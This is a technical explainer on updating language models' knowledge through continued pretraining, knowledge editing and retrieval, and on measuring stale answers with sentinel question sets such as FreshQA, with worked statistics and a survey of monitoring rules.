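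To retrain from scratch, a developer collects and filters text up to a new cutoff date, then trains a new model from random weights. The new model has no earlier knowledge to forget, but the developer must pay to train on all the old text as well as the new, and must repeat the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on newer text, which costs much less than training a new one from scratch. But this training changes the same weights that hold older knowledge, so the model can forget some of it. The usual protection is replay, which mixes some older text into each round of training.

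In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how close continued pretraining comes to retraining. They divided Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models with three billion parameters on each month's text as if it had just appeared. They started each model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. In the largest runs, they then added about 2.9 billion tokens from each of the next 113 months, for a total of 440 billion. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one for every two years of data, on 1.16 trillion tokens altogether.

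Let E(i, j) be the logarithm of a model's perplexity on text from month j after its update for month i, and E\*(j) the same figure for the model retrained in July 2024. The score is

R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E\*(j).

The table compares three mixtures of new and old text. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher than the retrained model's. Except in the first row, the scores are for text from about the same date as the latest update.

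| Test text | New text only | Half new, half old | All months equally | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web, earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| General web, current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
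| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Changed text in Wikipedia | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.035 |

Training on new text alone gave the best result for the current month but the most forgetting. Half replay removed most of the forgetting. Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, from month to month. This brought the scores to −0.002 for earlier months and 0.016 for the current one. On general web text, continued pretraining matched or beat periodic retraining with 2.6 times less computation. Part of its advantage on current text comes from being updated monthly, while the latest retrained model could be almost two years old. When Li and colleagues halved the total training data to 220 billion tokens, the same recipe no longer matched periodic retraining.

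The best amount of replay depends on whether the useful text is in older or newer crawls. Old web pages explain mathematics as well as new ones do, and NumPy, a programming library from 1995, appears most in the earlier crawls. PyTorch, another library, came out in 2016, so the first years of the archive contain nothing about it. If every month gets an equal share, the newest month makes up less than 1% of the last training round.

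Another drawback of replay is that old text contains old facts. Replaying a page from 2021 trains the model again on the claim that Tom Wolf governs Pennsylvania. In the Wikipedia test, the closest to a test of changed facts, half replay made little difference and equal shares were slightly harmful. The models were also often best at predicting a month's Wikipedia text years after training on that month's crawl. Training on a new crawl may therefore not give a model the newest facts, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that new crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia.

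The 113 updates in the largest runs took about 4,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 40 hours per update, but leading commercial models are much larger. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many stale answers an update would correct. Li and colleagues built question-and-answer tests too, but their models scored too low on them to show clear trends.

### Answers gained and lost

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with one to eight billion parameters on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models by counting their answers to questions drawn from daily news.

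On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, the update changed 25.3% of OLMo 2 7B's answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 12.2 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16.0% and 14.2%. Some of these changes may reflect guessing, since a guess is often right on a true-or-false question. On multiple-choice questions about the same period, the update corrected 5.2% of Llama's answers and made 2.1% wrong.

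Overall forgetting was small. Average scores on 13 general tasks changed by at most 0.01, and five of the six models improved on facts from before their cutoff. Öncel and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to old pages in the new crawls, where only 30% to 40% of web addresses are new. These old pages provide replay without the developer adding any.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from new facts. The average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff, but it also rose by 0.028 on questions from articles published too late for the new training text to cover. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models did not simply memorise pages. It also suggests that much of the improvement comes from better background knowledge or handling of the questions.

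Later training can also change how much a model gains from an update. When researchers turned two updated models into assistants, training on preferred answers removed part of Llama 3.1 8B's gain but increased OLMo 2 7B's.

### Editing one answer

Knowledge editing needs only the new fact, not a new collection of text. A method called ROME first finds the layer with the most influence on an answer. It then changes that layer's weight matrix W by adding the product of two lists of numbers:

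W ← W + uvᵀ.

If x is the hidden state that enters the layer, the output changes by u(v · x). An edit that replaces Wolf with Shapiro uses a v that responds to the question about Pennsylvania's governor and a u that pushes the answer towards Shapiro. The edit doesn't change the answer to another question whose hidden state is at right angles to v, but if the two overlap, it pushes that answer too.

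*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that editing one fact in a model tends to affect other facts stored in similar parts of the weights, even if they are unrelated to the edited fact or contradict it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) warns that the usual checks, which look at other facts about the same person or place, often miss such changes.

Two later methods try to handle more edits. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, while WISE stores its changes separately and applies them when the model answers.

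### Half a million changes from Wikidata

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on a much longer series of updates. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, compares copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turns the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. Some differences don't reflect changes in the world. For example, one question is about who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian scholar. The benchmark therefore tests how much information a model can absorb more than how well it replaces old answers.

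When Thede and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B one fact at a time, the editing methods ROME and MEMIT reduced its accuracy to nearly zero within about 250 edits, far fewer than Vietnam's provincial reform alone would require. A third method, WISE, lasted longer, but accuracy returned to its starting level within 10,000 edits. Applying 10,000 edits at once with MEMIT prevented the collapse but left the model less accurate than before editing.

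The researchers compared editing with two simpler approaches, LoRA and retrieval. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. In a variant, they merged the old and new weights after each batch, keeping 75% of the old values and 25% of the new. The retrieval system stored every new question with its answer and gave the model the two entries most similar to the user's question. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average accuracy over the eight batches.

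| Method | Updated facts | Same facts, reworded | Two facts combined | Facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| LoRA | 62.8% | 56.3% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8% | 59.8% | 47.7% | 58.2% |
| Retrieval | 99.2% | 86.2% | 49.7% | 56.3% |

Retrieval was the most accurate method, at 99.2%, but it roughly doubled the time per answer. That figure overstates how well retrieval works, because the store contained the exact test question with its answer. Models did much worse in HoH, where they searched a mixture of current and outdated documents.

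LoRA worked well for about the first 100,000 updates and then declined. On Mistral 7B its average accuracy was 29.2%, compared with 48.8% before any update. Merging prevented this decline, but its gain in the table probably overstates how many facts the model learned, since accuracy also rose by 11 points on facts that should not have changed. The model had perhaps learned the expected style of answer.

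Questions that combine two facts remained hard for every method. For example, answering "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires knowing that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. Because the question doesn't mention the iPod, a search for similar questions may miss the second fact. The retrieval system found both facts in only 10% of cases.

### What else changes with a new minister

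In the invented example of the finance minister, Adler resigns and Brandt takes over. An edit that makes the model answer "Brandt" to "Who is the finance minister?" should also change its answers about who is accountable to parliament for the finance ministry, what office Adler holds and, if Brandt belongs to another party, which party runs the ministry. It should not change the model's answers about the country's currency. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction with the example of a new US president, who brings a new first lady but not a new capital.

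*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these further changes "ripple effects," introduced a test for them called RippleEdits, and found that editing methods often missed them. Newer methods do better but still miss many. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, on 100 separate edits, its method got 26% of the logical consequences right, compared with 21% for AlphaEdit and 19% for MEMIT.

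Whether an edited model answers correctly also depends on how the question refers to the subject. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. A user might ask for the profession of Prince's sibling, or for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Models edited with SUIT or AlphaEdit answered about half of the first type of question correctly and none of the second. Several reported scores are exactly 0% or 100%, so some of these categories may contain few questions.

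ROME's formula suggests why an edit can miss related facts and disturb unrelated ones. A question about who answers for the ministry may produce a hidden state that overlaps little with v, so the edit hardly affects the answer. Training on news reports avoids some of this because the reports describe Brandt doing the job as well as taking it.

Tests with invented edits may exaggerate the problem. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, point out that some benchmarks insert falsehoods, such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, that contradict many other facts. A real change, such as the appointment of a new minister, contradicts far less of what a model has learned. After training on such falsehoods, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

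Zheng and colleagues invented plausible elections, tournaments and disasters for 2030 to 2035. A larger model wrote news articles and practice questions about them, marking outdated answers and needless refusals as undesirable. Training on this material raised accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods. Combining this training with retrieval gave the best results.

### Newer editing methods and sparse updates

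Research from 2026 has not settled how many edits a model can take. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports little damage after 5,000 edits. The two papers use different tests, so their numbers do not show which method is better.

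*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that applying edits together preserves a model's general abilities better than applying them one after another. A developer could therefore keep the original weights and reapply all the edits together whenever a new one is added, though the MEMIT result shows that avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee accurate answers. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) returns to retrieval, fetching the edits relevant to each question.

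Sparse memory finetuning limits the damage in models with memory layers, which are large tables from which each token reads only a few entries. It changes only the entries that the new material uses much more than ordinary text does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), training on new facts lowered the F1 score on Natural Questions by 89% when all the weights could change, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates. The models learned the new facts equally well in all three cases.

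Öncel and colleagues found little forgetting, but their training material was very different from the material that led to these losses. A web crawl includes many old pages, which reinforce a model's older knowledge in a way that a narrow set of new facts does not.

Models may also learn less from sparse updates. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried the method on a model with half a billion parameters. The model gained 2.5 points on a medical exam and stayed within about one point of its original scores on two tests of forgetting. LoRA and full training raised the exam score more but clearly lowered the scores on both forgetting tests.

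### The day after an update

An updated model is a frozen model with a later cutoff, so its answers start to go out of date as soon as its new training text ends. Suppose a developer updates the model used for the invented set of 100 questions at regular intervals T, and each version reaches users a time d after its text ends. Even if every update succeeds completely, the average share of stale answers in a group with half-life h is the average of 1 − 2^(−t/h) over ages t from d to d + T. Across the whole set, in which 40 answers can change, the average number of stale answers is:

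| Delay before release | Update every year | Update every month |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| One month | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Monthly updates with a four-month delay still leave five outdated answers. Getting below two also requires a shorter delay, which leaves the developer less time to repeat the assistant training and test the result. The real numbers would be higher, because the updates in these experiments taught the models only some of the new facts. Even with a one-month delay, the assistant would still need a current document to name a minister who took office this morning.

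## Question sets relabelled on a schedule

New training text, edits and added documents can all fail to change an assistant's answers, so an operator has to check the answers users receive. A sentinel question set is a fixed list of questions that the operator asks the deployed assistant at intervals, each time checking whether the answers recorded as correct still are. These recorded answers are the labels missing from logs alone.

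1. The operator chooses the questions and records each correct answer with its source, the date of the check and the date the answer took effect.
2. On the day of each round, somebody compares every label with its source. If the answer has changed, the new label becomes current and the old one stays in the record with an end date.
3. The operator asks the assistant each question in a new chat, with the same search tools and instructions that users get.
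4. A grader compares each reply with the current label and all the earlier ones.

In July 2026, the record for the price of Germany's Deutschlandticket would hold €49 for 2024, €58 for 2025 and €63 for 2026. A reply of €63 is correct, €58 or €49 is stale, and €55 matches no label, so it is probably a confabulation. The grader counts refusals separately. The record needs earlier values from the start, because if it had begun in 2026 with only the current price, €49 would also look like a confabulation.

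An assistant that searches can give an outdated answer for several reasons. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates them by checking whether the retrieved pages contained the current answer, then running the model again with only the right pages. If the model succeeds with those but fails when the other pages are added, the other pages caused the error. This was the main problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an operator who saw the same pattern would gain little from retrieving more pages.

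### FreshQA

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, the best-known set of this kind. Researchers and freelancers wrote its 600 questions, 500 of them for testing. The test set began with 125 questions in each of four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | The answer almost never changes | The breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping |
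| Slow-changing | It typically changes over several years | The number of vehicle models Tesla offers |
| Fast-changing | It typically changes within a year or less | Brad Pitt's most recent film |
| False premise | The question contains a mistake | The round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play |

The categories are specific to FreshQA. *CRAG* (2024), another benchmark, uses "fast-changing" for answers that change up to once a day and "slow-changing" for those that change up to once a year. A tax threshold that changes every January is therefore fast-changing in FreshQA and slow-changing in CRAG.

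Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. A copy of one version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, also has fields for the source and up to ten accepted answers. On the project's page, FreshLLMs, the maintainers promise updates "weekly or upon request" and ask users to report outdated answers.

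The maintainers have mostly kept to that schedule. A copy of the page from ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists 54 dated versions over the 62 weeks to 6 May 2025. The longest gap ran from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025, so a label that expired just after the December version could have stayed wrong for more than six weeks. Updates continued until at least 21 April 2026, the date of the version used in *Search From the Start* (2026).

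The first results, from 26 April 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. None of the models could search the web. The best score was 46.4% when only the main answer had to be right and 32.0% when every statement in the reply did. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the questions with fast-changing answers.

Newer models do much better. On the FreshQA questions that Hu and colleagues selected, GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% without search and 85.7% with it. The percentages imply a set of only 49 questions, so the second score has a margin of error of about ten points.

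*LiveNewsBench* criticises FreshQA because strong models can answer many of its fixed questions without searching. This is a flaw in a test of search ability, but not in a sentinel set, whose operator wants to know whether users get the current answer, with or without a search.

A maintained question set can still contain outdated labels. Hu and colleagues checked the apparent failures of two leading models on questions from FreshQA and two similar benchmarks. Of the labelling errors they found, 76% were answers that had since changed, and another 10% were answers that the source page no longer supported.

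### New questions or new answers

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) avoids relabelling by asking new questions. Every Saturday, the researchers published about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Developers could submit answers until the next set appeared. The quiz writers supplied the questions and answers, so the researchers mainly had to run and check an extraction script.

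The researchers answered 300 of the questions using Google and got 96.7% right. Over the first year, GPT-3 scored 66.5% with current search results and 44.9% without them. GPT-3 tended to give outdated answers when the search results did not contain enough information. These old results show the value of current documents, but the set never repeats a question, so it cannot be used to find when a particular answer went out of date.

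*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same questions and automates the relabelling. Each of its 6,172 questions has a database query that fetches the current answer from Wikidata. One query finds Cristiano Ronaldo's current team, for example, and another finds that team's head coach. Meem and colleagues checked 1,000 answers by hand and promised to rerun the queries every quarter.

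The queries are easy to rerun, but their results include Wikidata's delays and mistakes. Most of the edits to footballers' teams that Shrinivasan and Razniewski checked were late additions or corrections. A grader who trusted a label from Wikidata could mark a current answer wrong until a volunteer updated the entry. A later correction could also make an answer that was never right look outdated.

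Meem and colleagues published labels for December 2021 and December 2023. On the simpler questions, GPT-3.5 matched 13.6% of the older labels and 11.7% of the newer ones. It failed on most questions even for a date its training covered, so the two years of change can explain few of its errors.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) replaces the database with live websites. Each question has a script that opens a page, finds the relevant element and computes the answer. These scripts can label facts that change daily, but a page redesign could break a script or make it read the wrong number.

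| Set | How labels stay current | Recurring work | Likely source of label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | People review old answers | Checks about once a week | Changes between reviews |
| RealTime QA | New questions replace old ones | Extracting about 30 questions a week | Mistakes in the quiz or extraction |
| PAT-Questions | Database queries | Running the queries, with some checks by hand | Late or wrong database entries |
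| Live-page scripts | Code reads the source page | Repairing scripts | Page redesigns |

A company with 200 questions about its own products or local rules could reasonably check them by hand. If each label takes three minutes, a round takes ten hours. Queries or scripts could check facts that have a reliable official source, leaving people more time for questions that need judgement, such as those about clinical advice.

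### Correct answers marked wrong

If nobody relabels a question set as the facts change, it gradually starts to count outdated answers as correct. Suppose an assistant answers all 200 questions correctly, and 30 of the answers then change. Under the old labels, the assistant would still score 200 if it repeated its original answers, but only 170 if it gave the current ones.

| Assistant a year later | Score with old labels | Score with current labels |
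|---|---|---|
| Still gives all its old answers | 200 | 170 |
| Gives all the current answers | 170 | 200 |

With the old labels, the outdated assistant appears perfect and the current one appears to have got worse.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for this effect in five widely used benchmarks. In one of them, SelfAware, the label for the world's most populous country is China, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and an automated search looked up current answers in July 2025. Jiang and colleagues then compared eight models' answers with both the old labels and the current answers. The last two columns below are shares of the changeable questions only.

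| Benchmark | Released | Changeable questions | Labels reported as expired | GPT-4o-mini's current answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% of 11,313 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% of 3,270 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% of 7,830 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% of 817 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% of 2,475 | 28% | 22% |

Across the eight models, 8% to 24% of answers to changeable questions matched the current facts but counted as wrong under the old labels. The effect on a total score is smaller because most questions in each benchmark are evergreen. GPT-4o-mini would lose about 0.4 points on TriviaQA and 4.5 on TruthfulQA.

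The reported shares of expired labels are less reliable, because they do not fit the other results. On BoolQ, 77.8% of GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the current facts, including 17.1% that the old labels marked wrong. The other 60.7% matched both the current facts and the old labels, so at least 60.7% of the labels were still correct and at most 39.3% had expired. On Natural Questions, the reported figures imply that the model answered 99% of the changed questions correctly but only 17% of the unchanged ones. The results would make more sense if the column gave the share of labels that were still correct. Inconsistent matching by the language model that compared the answers could also explain part of the conflict.

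The automated search made mistakes too. Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers accurate, though they agreed with each other only moderately. In one step, a language model also had instructions to accept evidence even if it was "not the most recent", so some of the supposedly current answers may have been outdated. With about one label in ten wrong, an operator could easily miss a five-point rise in stale answers. Automated search can suggest which labels have changed, but a person should confirm each change against an official source.

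Old documents attached to the questions can cause further errors. BoolQ, for example, supplies a passage with each question. Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the current facts 2.7 points more often than with the old labels when it answered without the passages, but it agreed with the old labels 12.2 points more often when it was given them.

### How many questions a round needs

If a share p of n independently sampled questions gets a stale answer, the usual 95% interval is

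p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 200 questions and 15% of answers stale, the margin of error is about five percentage points. This is accurate enough to show that a problem exists, but not to detect a small change between two rounds.

Suppose the share rises from p₁ = 5% to p₂ = 10%, and the operator draws new questions for each round. Let p̄ be the average of the two shares. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% false-alarm rate, each round needs

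n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 435

questions. At RealTime QA's rate of 30 a week, collecting them would take more than 14 weeks.

Repeating the same questions reduces the number needed to about 160, because the operator can count the answers that changed. If errors only accumulate, 5% of the answers go from correct to stale between rounds and none go the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way 3.1% of the time and five would do so 6.3% of the time, so a test at the 5% level needs at least six changes. With 157 questions, the chance of six or more is 80%.

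Answers can also change from wrong to correct, as the day-to-day changes in Full Fact's test showed. If 7% of answers went from correct to stale and 2% went from stale to correct, the net rise in errors would still be five points, but the operator would need about 280 questions to detect it. Asking each question several times per round would reduce this random variation.

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. The answers to ten questions about one tax law may all change on the same day, so those questions provide much less information than ten unrelated ones. FreshQA's automatic grader agreed with people on about 96% of answers. In a set of 200 answers, that means about eight disagreements, almost as many as the ten stale answers expected at a 5% rate. A person should therefore review at least the answers that the grader marks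 wrong or stale.

### Half-life, harm and unchanged controls

A random sample of users' questions spends much of its capacity on facts that never change. With the mix in the invented set of 100 questions, a random sample of 200 would contain about 120 timeless questions. An operator could instead choose 20 timeless questions, 105 with a half-life of four years and 75 with a half-life of one year, then weight each group's result by its share of real use:

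overall stale share = 0.60 p_timeless + 0.25 p_4-year + 0.15 p_1-year.

After 18 months, the expected margin of error falls from 5.0 points to 2.6. An operator using random sampling would need almost four times as many questions to get the same margin. The calculation assumes that the operator has put the questions in the right groups and that the answers classed as timeless don't change. The half-lives can also guide the schedule. An operator might review questions from the one-year group monthly and those from the four-year group quarterly, with an extra check whenever a new law or price list takes effect.

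The average gives little weight to rare questions where a stale answer could cause serious harm, such as those about the maximum dose of a drug. An operator can list all known questions of this kind separately and treat each stale answer as an incident to correct, however small the overall percentage. If 60 such questions, sampled at random from a larger group, produced no stale answers, the true rate in that group could still be almost 5%.

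The set also needs control questions, whose answers have not changed, to show when a model reports a change that never happened. It needs more of them than the six in the July 2026 consumer test. In a sentinel set, most mutable questions serve as controls in any round because their answers have not changed since the last one. If accuracy falls equally on changed and unchanged facts, a software fault is a more likely cause than outdated knowledge.

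### Secrecy and facts outside the set

A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them and leave similar answers outdated. Public questions can also end up in training data without anyone intending to cheat. An operator should therefore keep the questions private and show the team that corrects the assistant only the type of failure and a few examples. If one answer gives an outdated drug dose, the team should check the entire source of dosing information, because correcting only that answer would improve the score without helping users who ask about other drugs.

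The questions are hard to keep completely secret when another company runs the model, because they pass through its systems every round. Replacing some of them each time limits the risk. The operator can fix the selection rule in advance so that nobody can choose easy replacements. For a different kind of audit, *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) excluded 2,400 previously used questions, then took the first 400 of the rest in an order set by a hash, a code computed from each question's identifier. The same method could select questions from user logs for a sentinel set. The reduction in sample size applies only to questions kept from one round to the next.

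A fixed question set cannot detect a change in a fact that none of its questions covers. If every question about family law concerns divorce, an amendment to inheritance law will not affect the score. *DynaQuest* (2025) instead compares versions of Wikipedia pages and writes questions about the differences. An operator could do the same with official gazettes, guideline updates and price lists. Because the answers to these questions have all just changed, the results cannot be used to estimate how often users get outdated answers, and they should be kept separate from those of the main set.

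### Official monitoring requirements

Official documents describe monitoring in more general terms. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2023, recommends monitoring how systems behave in production. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, issued in January 2025, encourages makers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan how they will monitor performance after release.

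None of these three documents prescribes a sentinel set or an interval for re-checking labels. Many general-purpose assistants also fall outside the EU's high-risk category and the US rules for medical devices. An operator who wants to measure stale answers therefore has to choose the questions, the schedule and the acceptable error rate. A dated record of labels and replies would let an outside auditor check the result.
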